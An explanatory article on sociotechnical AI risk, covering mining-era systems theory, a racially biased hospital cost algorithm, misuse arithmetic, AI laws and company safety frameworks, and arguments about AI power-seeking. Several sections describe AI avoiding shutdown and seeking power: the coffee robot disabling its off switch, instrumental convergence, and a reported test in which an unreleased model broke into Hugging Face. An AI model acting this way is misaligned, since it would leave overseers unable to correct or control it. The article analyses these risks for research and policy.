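# Sociotechnical risk from AI: large-scale harm without intent, autonomy or self-preservation drives

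## What a sociotechnical explanation of harm is

Sociotechnical risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm from the way AI systems, the people who use them, and the organisations and rules around them interact. Most public discussion of AI danger focuses on two other explanations, in which either a person with harmful aims uses a capable AI as a weapon or an AI system pursues its own goals against human interests. A sociotechnical explanation requires neither, because these interactions can hurt people even when the software meets its specification and the staff follow procedure. Engineers and social scientists have explained industrial accidents this way for decades. Some researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI at the scale of a whole civilisation, while others doubt that it applies at that scale.

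### Where the term comes from

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how mechanisation had affected the men at the coal face. The podcast notes in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* summarise the change. Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug coal from a short face and did every task itself. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, men worked in shifts along a much longer face, and no person or team saw the whole job. Efficiency rose, but morale suffered, miners blamed one another, and the mines needed new layers of management to coordinate work the old teams had coordinated themselves.

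Thirty years later, Trist (1981) described in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* how an alternative had emerged. Bamforth went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found that men in a new seam had revived the old team organisation at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Their output was high and accidents were rare, while the industry as a whole had absenteeism of about 20% and productivity that lagged behind its mechanisation. Trist took this as evidence against the rule, accepted throughout the industry, that technology determines how to organise the people who run it. In a 1950 paper he had proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system" of people and equipment, whose economic results and job satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between the two.

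*Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised portion of a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 14 groups each did one task for separate pay. The cutters, who earned by the yard, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, who earned by the ton, gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the next shift. On the other face, 41 men shared one pay packet and rotated through the jobs. The conventional face reached 78% of its estimated potential output, with 20% absence, while the other reached 95%, with 8.2% absence. About a quarter of all working time on the conventional face went on work that one group had made for another, although each group was doing its assigned task. Trist and colleagues caution that they compared only one pair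 of faces, which they thought was enough to show the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size.

In the sense inherited from this work, a sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology working together, and its behaviour depends on how they interact. This definition implies that inspecting the machines and the people separately will not reveal how the whole will behave. Trist meant this to hold at three levels: the work group, the whole organisation, and society at large. The mining evidence comes from work groups, but the argument about AI and civilisation applies to society at large, where researchers cannot compare two matched cases as they could with coal faces.

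### An algorithm that did what it was asked

A case from American medicine shows the same pattern, this time involving software. US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, software of this type is used to score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The product used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme.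 For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolling them.

The software worked as a predictor of cost, since patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The reason lay outside the software. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in medicine, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the mix of causes, lower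 spending led the software to underestimate Black patients' needs. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A tester who examined the product before the hospital switched it on would have found that it predicted cost well, with little racial skew, and did not use race as an input. Cost was not an unusual target, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products, including this one, by how well they predicted it. Doctors, the human safeguard, reduced the racial disparity only a little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. Drawing the patients with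 the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

All of these checks compare a part with its own specification, and the specification was the problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that benchmark results for accuracy, fairness or "alignment" describe a component and cannot on their own establish that the system around it is safe. (AUC is a standard score for predictive accuracy.) According to the paper, the developers of the hospital software were worried about bias but still missed it.

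Technical methods did find and reduce the harm. Obermeyer and colleagues found it with a fairly ordinary test, comparing the software's scores with medical records. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target from cost alone to a mix of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. But nobody could have learned from the software alone why to run that particular test. Someone had to know what the programme was for and how unequally American medicine spends its money.

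In system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than its parts, a *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, and it exists before any loss occurs. In this case, the hazard existed as soon as the hospital began to allocate nurses by predicted cost in a country that spends less on equally ill Black patients. The loss occurred when a sick patient went without a place. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for any potential source of harm, and counts a model's dangerous capabilities as hazards. That usage suits weapons risks, but it leads investigators to look for the danger inside the model, and a cost predictor has none inside it.

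### Intent, autonomy and self-preservation

Talk of dangerous AI tends to bundle three properties that are quite separate. *Intent* means aiming at a result, so that a system picks its outputs because they lead there. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a system can select and carry out actions with limited human intervention. That definition comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who stress that it implies nothing about consciousness. A *self-preservation drive* is a tendency to avoid shutdown or change, whether designers built it in or the system adopted it because it serves some other goal. Each can occur without the others:

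- **Intent alone:** a chess program searches for checkmate, but it moves only when a player asks for a move and closes at a click.
- **Autonomy alone:** a simple robot mower wanders a lawn all summer, turning at random whenever it meets a fence, with no plan for the grass and no reaction to the off switch.
- **Self-preservation alone:** a write-protected memory chip blocks every attempt to alter its contents and does nothing else.

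The trivial case of the chip shows that resistance to change is not alarming by itself. It becomes alarming in an agentic system, an AI that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of an objective, because staying switched on can help with many objectives. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this does not mean every capable AI will resist intervention. The hospital software, which only turned insurance claims into a number, had none of the three properties.

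A machine may lack intent while the people around it intend harm. Chin classifies each risk separately by whether anyone intends the harm and by whether it comes from humans, AI or both. A terrorist who uses a model to help build a biological weapon intends mass death, even though the model need not have any aim. In the hospital case, nobody wanted Black patients to go without care. Chin also avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

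A sociotechnical explanation does not require anyone to want the harm. It covers both honest oversight and recklessness, so people can still be at fault. The manufacturer chose cost on purpose, and saving money was part of the programme's goal. Obermeyer and colleagues consider this kind of bias especially pernicious because reasonable choices can produce it. The industrial disasters that Kroll and colleagues review are harder to forgive, because the dangers were well known beforehand and social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on them.

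### How large a harm the dispute is about

A biased care programme can hurt many people without threatening a civilisation, so the argument about larger harms needs a different measure. *Civilisational risk* is the risk of lasting damage to a civilisation's ability to function, govern itself or recover. It includes extinction, but also outcomes that are much less final.

*Existential catastrophe* is a narrower term than civilisational damage. Following the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, Sienicki and Sienicki use it for outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's long-term potential. They distinguish three: human extinction, a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild enough to have a viable future, and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any meaningful influence over where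 civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it. A century of broken institutions followed by recovery would be civilisational damage but not an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not be permanent.

A little probability makes the gap plain. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E for any of the three permanent outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of E in two:

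P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. Even if C is likely, E may not be, because Q may be high. The last term covers permanent loss without a preceding catastrophe, such as a slow, irreversible handover of decisions to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for these terms, but the equation helps readers avoid treating evidence for one term as evidence for another.

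The dispute over sociotechnical harm concerns civilisational risk. It extends to existential catastrophe only if someone also argues that the damage could never be undone. Not all of the sociotechnical safety specialists who supply the method accept that extension. Kroll and colleagues reject the "existential risk" framing outright because, they argue, speculation about future inventions draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems.

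The central claim is that AI could do lasting damage to a civilisation even if no system wants anything, acts on its own or resists being switched off. It would be enough for very many people and institutions to rely on AI output in ways that spread the same errors and weaken their ability to notice those errors, decide for themselves and recover.

Standard lists of AI risks do not always have an obvious category for such a claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey) of 272 experts, has an entry on dangerous capabilities that attributes mass harm to malicious people, misaligned AI systems or system failure. The hospital software had no malicious user and no goals to misalign, and it predicted what its makers built it to predict. A separate entry, on competitive races that push developers to release unsafe systems, is a closer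 fit.

In the misuse model, the risk comes from what a capable AI lets a person with harmful aims do. A rival view is that catastrophe requires an agentic system with goals of its own. Safety scientists hold that accidents arise from the whole system, sometimes when every part is working. The accumulative view is that many smaller harms can weaken a society, without anyone directing the process, until an ordinary shock brings it down. Sceptics answer that societies notice harm and correct it, as the maker of the hospital software began to do after outsiders showed it the figures.

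## The view that AI risk comes from people misusing capable tools

The most familiar explanation of how AI could cause a disaster is the misuse model, in which a capable AI gives people with harmful aims the means to act on them. Lawmakers and AI companies have written many of their safety rules to address misuse.

### What the misuse model does well

The misuse view is appealing because it offers more practical guidance than most other accounts of AI risk. An official who adopts it knows whom to worry about (people who want to kill but lack the skill), how the harm would happen (the AI supplies the skill), what to measure (whether unskilled people do better with the AI than without it) and when to intervene (before the AI helps them).

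OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether an AI is safe enough to release, turns these strengths into five criteria that a capability must meet to get OpenAI's closest attention. There must be a plausible causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, and a way to test for it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been impossible to cause at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible remedy exists.

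An AI reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not release such an AI until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient.

Such thresholds can delay a company's work and raise its costs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, then its newest AI, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had by then paused training for about two weeks and made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. But one of the two events behind these measures fits the misuse model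 badly, because no malicious user was involved. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's framework treats a "misaligned model" as a separate route to harm.

### The arithmetic of misuse

Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction refers to "additional expected harm", according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. A short formula captures the idea:

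extra expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

The extra expected harm from AI misuse is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, where N is the number of attempts to cause harm, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, p₁ is the chance that it succeeds with AI, and H is the harm from one success. Suppose terrorists make 10 attempts, AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success causes 10,000 casualties. The extra expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2,000 casualties, though the most likely outcome is still that every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to about 26%.

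Companies and governments can lower each term. Vetting customers lowers N, and training the AI to refuse dangerous requests lowers p₁. Monitoring can lower H by catching a user before the damage spreads. Measures unrelated to AI, such as vaccines and hospital beds, can also lower H.

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, although an easier weapon may lead more people to try. If AI also raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, expected casualties would rise by 3,500, from 1,000 (10 × 0.01 × 10,000) to 4,500 (15 × 0.03 × 10,000).

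The choice of baseline, p₀, also matters. If two companies' AIs each raise the chance of success to 3%, either company can correctly say that its AI adds nothing because its rival's is already on sale, even though together they have added 2,000 expected casualties. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. However, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous AI without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

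None of these repairs helps when nobody is trying to cause harm, because N is then zero and the formula gives zero whatever the other numbers are. Suppose a million people ask an AI about a common medicine and follow the same mistaken answer, which raises each person's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points. The expected toll is 1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000 deaths, equal to the number of casualties in the terrorism example. The misuse model still gives zero, however many people follow the advice, because none of them meant any harm.

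A defender of the misuse model could count every use of the AI as an "attempt", which would make the formula give the right total but lose most of what made the model useful. There would be no culprit to vet and no harmful request to refuse, and nobody would think to run a test comparing attackers with and without AI. A better defence is that the model was only meant to count misuse, so a zero means only that there was no misuse, which doesn't rule out other dangers. That is fair, as long as the people who write the rules interpret the zero that way.

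### Testing the model on novices in a laboratory

The term p₁ − p₀ can be measured, at least in part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no hands-on laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their target was adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease.

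The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received a protocol or guidance on which reagents to pick from the inventory. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Cloning went less well because the chatbots often produced wrong DNA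 sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. For the whole core sequence, the figure was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the same ratio applied to the terrorists above, their chance of success would rise from 1% to 1.32%, and the extra expected harm would be about 320 casualties, not 2,000. The 95% interval for that harm runs from 310 fewer casualties to 1,350 more. This is only an illustration, since finishing a laboratory exercise is very different from carrying out an attack, but it shows how experimental data can constrain a guess about risk.

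The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and they warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The chatbots are now well out of date, as the newest, Claude Opus 4.1, was released four days before the trial ended in August 2025.

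Even so, the exercise is a point in the misuse model's favour, because it shows that people can use the model to make predictions and find out if they were wrong. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both numbers were too high. There is no equally clear test of the claim that AI could damage a civilisation through ordinary use.

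### When people supply the planning

One version of the misuse model extends to existential catastrophe, well beyond the threat posed by a student with a chatbot. It starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI becomes an existential danger when it combines advanced capability, the ability to plan, and an understanding of what gaining power would achieve. In this version, a catastrophe still requires all three, but the AI itself needs only advanced capability. People already know how to plan and pursue power, so they can supply the other two.

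In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible works out that it should turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the misuse version, the AI is superb at optimising production but has no strategic sense. A person who wants power breaks a scheme to gain it into steps the AI can carry out, makes the difficult judgements, hides the operation and expands it. That person ends up controlling infrastructure, information and resources, and everyone else permanently loses any say in the future. This would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

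Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a loose precedent on a far smaller scale. The worm had no agency, and people spent years planning the attack and gathering intelligence for it. A highly capable AI would be useful for many more purposes than a worm, and once it existed, copying it would cost almost nothing.

If the argument is right, the danger could arrive early, because AI may become very capable before it becomes good at long-term strategy. Work on stopping AI from forming bad goals might also come too late, or fail to address this danger, since a would-be ruler needs an AI that faithfully does what it is told.

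One objection is that the person and the AI, taken together, do plan and do understand power. The pair is therefore an agent of the kind Carlsmith describes, and the argument has merely moved the agency from one place to another. Defenders of the misuse version answer that where the agency sits makes a practical difference:

- **Prevention:** police, treaties and access controls can restrain people, whereas an AI with dangerous goals is an unsolved technical problem.
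- **Detection:** a person who directs an AI has to communicate with it and move resources around, which leaves traces that an AI's internal reasoning may not.
- **Scale:** one person can direct only so many AI systems at a time, while autonomous systems have no such bottleneck.

This is good advice about where to put safeguards, but it concedes the objection's main point. The argument places agency in the human instead of the machine, so the pair still has a purpose and a plan, and the argument doesn't show that a catastrophe could happen without anyone aiming at one. The point about scale is also getting weaker. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical partly because it can find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step, and a hacker whose tools need less guidance can run more of them.

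### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in the Act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this must be a risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". A California State Assembly committee analysis has the same wording.

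The incident must also involve the AI doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore covers both of the usual explanations, malicious people and uncontrolled machines. It does not cover the harm to the million people who followed bad medical advice. The 2,000 deaths among them are 40 times the Act's threshold, but the Act requires a single incident, and these deaths happened one at a time in separate homes. A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty AI was the single incident, but giving wrong advice is still not one of the Act's three kinds of conduct. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology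 must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

CalMatters (2025) reports that critics have noticed some of these gaps. They complain that the definition omits AI's ability to spread disinformation, and that the Act does not reach governments that use AI to score people in ways that can deprive them of services. But a narrow law has some merit. A developer can tell whether 50 people have died in an explosion more easily than whether public debate has got worse, and the legislature said it wanted targeted measures that would not burden smaller companies.

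New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is unlikely to differ much from California's law. CalMatters cites a report in City & State New York that the state would substantially rewrite the act, largely to match California's language. Developers in New York must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers, whereas California generally allows 15 days. But a shorter deadline does not widen the set of harms that must be reported, and New York's law has the same gap as California's if it uses the same definition of catastrophe.

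The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, adds harmful manipulation to a list otherwise much like California's, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the Code, describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. This description clearly covers a campaign to mislead a million voters, but probably not an AI that gives a million voters the same wrong information by mistake, because that distortion isn't strategic.

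The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include negative effects on elections, public debate, public health and people's wellbeing. A recommendation algorithm could count as a risk even if it worked as designed and nobody abused it, so this law comes closer than the others to a sociotechnical view of harm. But it covers an AI only if the AI is, or is part of, one of these large services. It also sets no numerical threshold for harm, like California's 50 casualties, so companies and regulators can argue indefinitely about whether an effect on public debate is big enough to matter.

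### How two companies have treated persuasion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on this question. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks the company tested for. By spring 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in Fortune that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

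OpenAI's explanation was that many of the problems with persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for its framework. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The most likely ones are novelty, since propaganda is very old, and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow decline in people's ability to judge things for themselves would not be instantaneous, and people disagree about whether it could be reversed.

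OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its AI should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this approach, arguing that although persuasion needs a response from society, OpenAI should still track it or at least keep it as a subject for research.

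A sociotechnical researcher would agree with OpenAI that a release decision about one AI is a clumsy way to deal with harm spread across a whole society. But society can respond only to what it knows about, and OpenAI was in a good position to measure how persuasive its AI was becoming.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again a year later, for legal reasons. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices meet the new laws and codes. It sets out three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

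In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, prompted by hacking and the escape of its own model rather than by influence on users. A more relevant change came in October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and that its AI should help people make their own decisions. OpenAI added that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. So OpenAI's most relevant protection against dependence on AI is a guideline for model behaviour, and the company does not use measured levels of dependence to decide whether to release a model.

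Google DeepMind first included a threshold for manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. The threshold covers powerful capabilities that "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the threshold and was still the latest edition in late September 2026. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, labels the threshold exploratory.

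The new edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also adds a lower class of warning levels, one of which covers weapons that would cause significant but not severe harm. For manipulation, it adds no such level but recommends a higher level of security to protect the AI's files against insiders and outside criminals. That makes sense if the concern is a propagandist using a stolen AI, and the contents page lists harmful manipulation under "Misuse". But stronger security does not stop an AI that nobody has stolen from manipulating ordinary users when it answers their questions.

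### Manipulation and autonomy in the international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the closest thing the field has to a consensus document, makes the same division. It drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts manipulation under malicious use, with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but puts risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, with the effects of AI on jobs.

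Sorting cases by intent helps decide who should act, because catching propagandists and protecting people's judgement are different jobs. It is less useful for measuring influence. A chatbot's answer about a ballot measure can change someone's vote whether it reflects a propaganda campaign, a factual error or a good argument. If people stop checking such answers, they become easier to mislead, whether or not anyone is trying to mislead them.

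## The view that catastrophe requires an AI with goals of its own

Much of the research on human extinction from AI is about agentic systems rather than malicious users or honest mistakes. The concern is what could happen if a very capable system had an objective that conflicted with human interests. The argument does not assume that anyone builds such a system to be hostile or to protect itself, because a self-preservation drive can follow from almost any goal.

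### How self-preservation follows from other goals

Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because certain behaviour helps with nearly every goal: improving itself, keeping its goals from changing, protecting itself and gathering resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot, which by its own standard should try hard to avoid being unplugged, because it could then play no more chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that very smart adults keep disputing this, although his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to friends.

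Almost any goal can give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. An article in Scientific American describes a hypothetical robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose the coffee has a 95% chance of arriving if the robot keeps running, and a 5% chance if someone switches it off, since somebody else might fetch it. Disabling the off switch then raises the chance of success by up to 90 percentage points, which gives the robot a reason to do it even without a fear of death. The incentive disappears when the job is finished, or when a replacement would do it equally well. A robot that also gave enough weight to obeying its owner would leave the switch alone.

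*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this reasoning its usual form in two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent AI could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

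The orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to become wise and kind, while the instrumental convergence thesis addresses the belief that a modest goal makes an AI safe. Bostrom suggests that even an AI that only had to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to check and recheck that it had made them properly, as long as it had nothing better to do.

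Bostrom adds some limits. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may not benefit from grabbing resources. He also thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Ordinary chess programs do not defend their off switches. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out three conditions that help explain why. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is accurate enough to represent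 what the system would gain from power over people, including what would happen if it stopped them from turning it off. A chess program plans, but its model covers only the board and so does not include its off switch. Carlsmith excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, for the same reason.

An AI that can only answer questions could still meet all three conditions. Carlsmith's test is whether it picks its answers because they promote its objectives. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request, but has no objective of its own that the plan serves, does not count as an agentic planner.

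Carlsmith then builds a six-step argument about the years up to 2070. In this scenario, systems that meet the conditions become possible and affordable, and developers have strong incentives to build them. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that merely look good enough to deploy. Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended, doing more than $1 trillion of damage. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, which amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for all six in April 2021. A year later he had raised the figure to more than 10%.

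### Why agency could make recovery harder

Carlsmith's best reason for singling out agents is that they could make a catastrophe harder to clean up. Nuclear contamination is hard to remove, but a power-seeking AI would also anticipate what the people trying to contain it would do next, and it might be better at this than they are.

If every attempt to remove a hazard has a 20% chance of working, the hazard has about an 11% chance of surviving ten attempts (0.8¹⁰). If the first attempt has the same 20% chance but the hazard adapts, so that each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, its chance of surviving ten attempts is about 65%, and a hundred more attempts would hardly lower it.

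Hazards are not always clearly passive or active, because people may actively defend a passive one. Companies that sold asbestos, for example, resisted its removal. If a society came to depend on an AI for its daily work, people might likewise defend the AI's position without any effort on its part. But human defenders are usually no cleverer than their opponents, and courts and voters can overrule them. Carlsmith's argument is about an AI that might be cleverer than its human opponents and that courts and voters might be unable to overrule.

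This reasoning supports the claim that agency makes a catastrophe more likely and harder to reverse, but not the much stronger claim that catastrophe requires agency. Carlsmith holds only the weaker claim. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the harm from a system that doesn't seek power before that harm reached an existential scale. But he also writes that there are many other ways to worry about AI, even about existential catastrophe. Omohundro and Bostrom describe what goal-seeking systems would do and leave open what other systems might do to a society. People tend to assume the stronger claim without stating it when they reason that an AI must be safe because it has no goals.

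In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales gives reasons to doubt that inference. He assumes that no AI agent is as insatiable as the paperclip-maker, that no single actor dominates the world, and that change is slow enough for people to follow. He still finds it plausible, though not necessarily likely, that disinformation, unemployment, accidents and new weapons could worsen one another until they caused an existential catastrophe. However, several of these harms also involve malicious people, and his scenario includes more limited AI agents, so he has not shown that a catastrophe could happen without any agency.

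### A challenge to the power-seeking argument

Even the weaker claim depends on how likely capable agents are to seek dangerous amounts of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading arguments do not establish that this is likely. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. The argument for existential catastrophe also needs the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

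Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which defines the power of a situation *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Power is roughly the ability to do well later, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options have at least as much power as those with fewer under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, in a precise sense of "most". Their model treats shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

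In a simplified version of the count, an agent can shut down or end up in any of four other states, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. Shutdown has the highest reward in one-fifth of the possible ways to assign five different rewards to the five states.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that an agent that avoids shutdown has not thereby disempowered humanity, and that Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture to connect the two. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. With 100 such states in the simplified case, the agent chooses Dreamland in 96% of the shuffles. This may be an easy fix for the danger. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one, in which case counting states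 is weak evidence of what agents will do.

He also objects that agents do not get their values at random. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not just lucky, because upbringing and moral learning made the opposite preference unlikely. Training could do the same for an AI.

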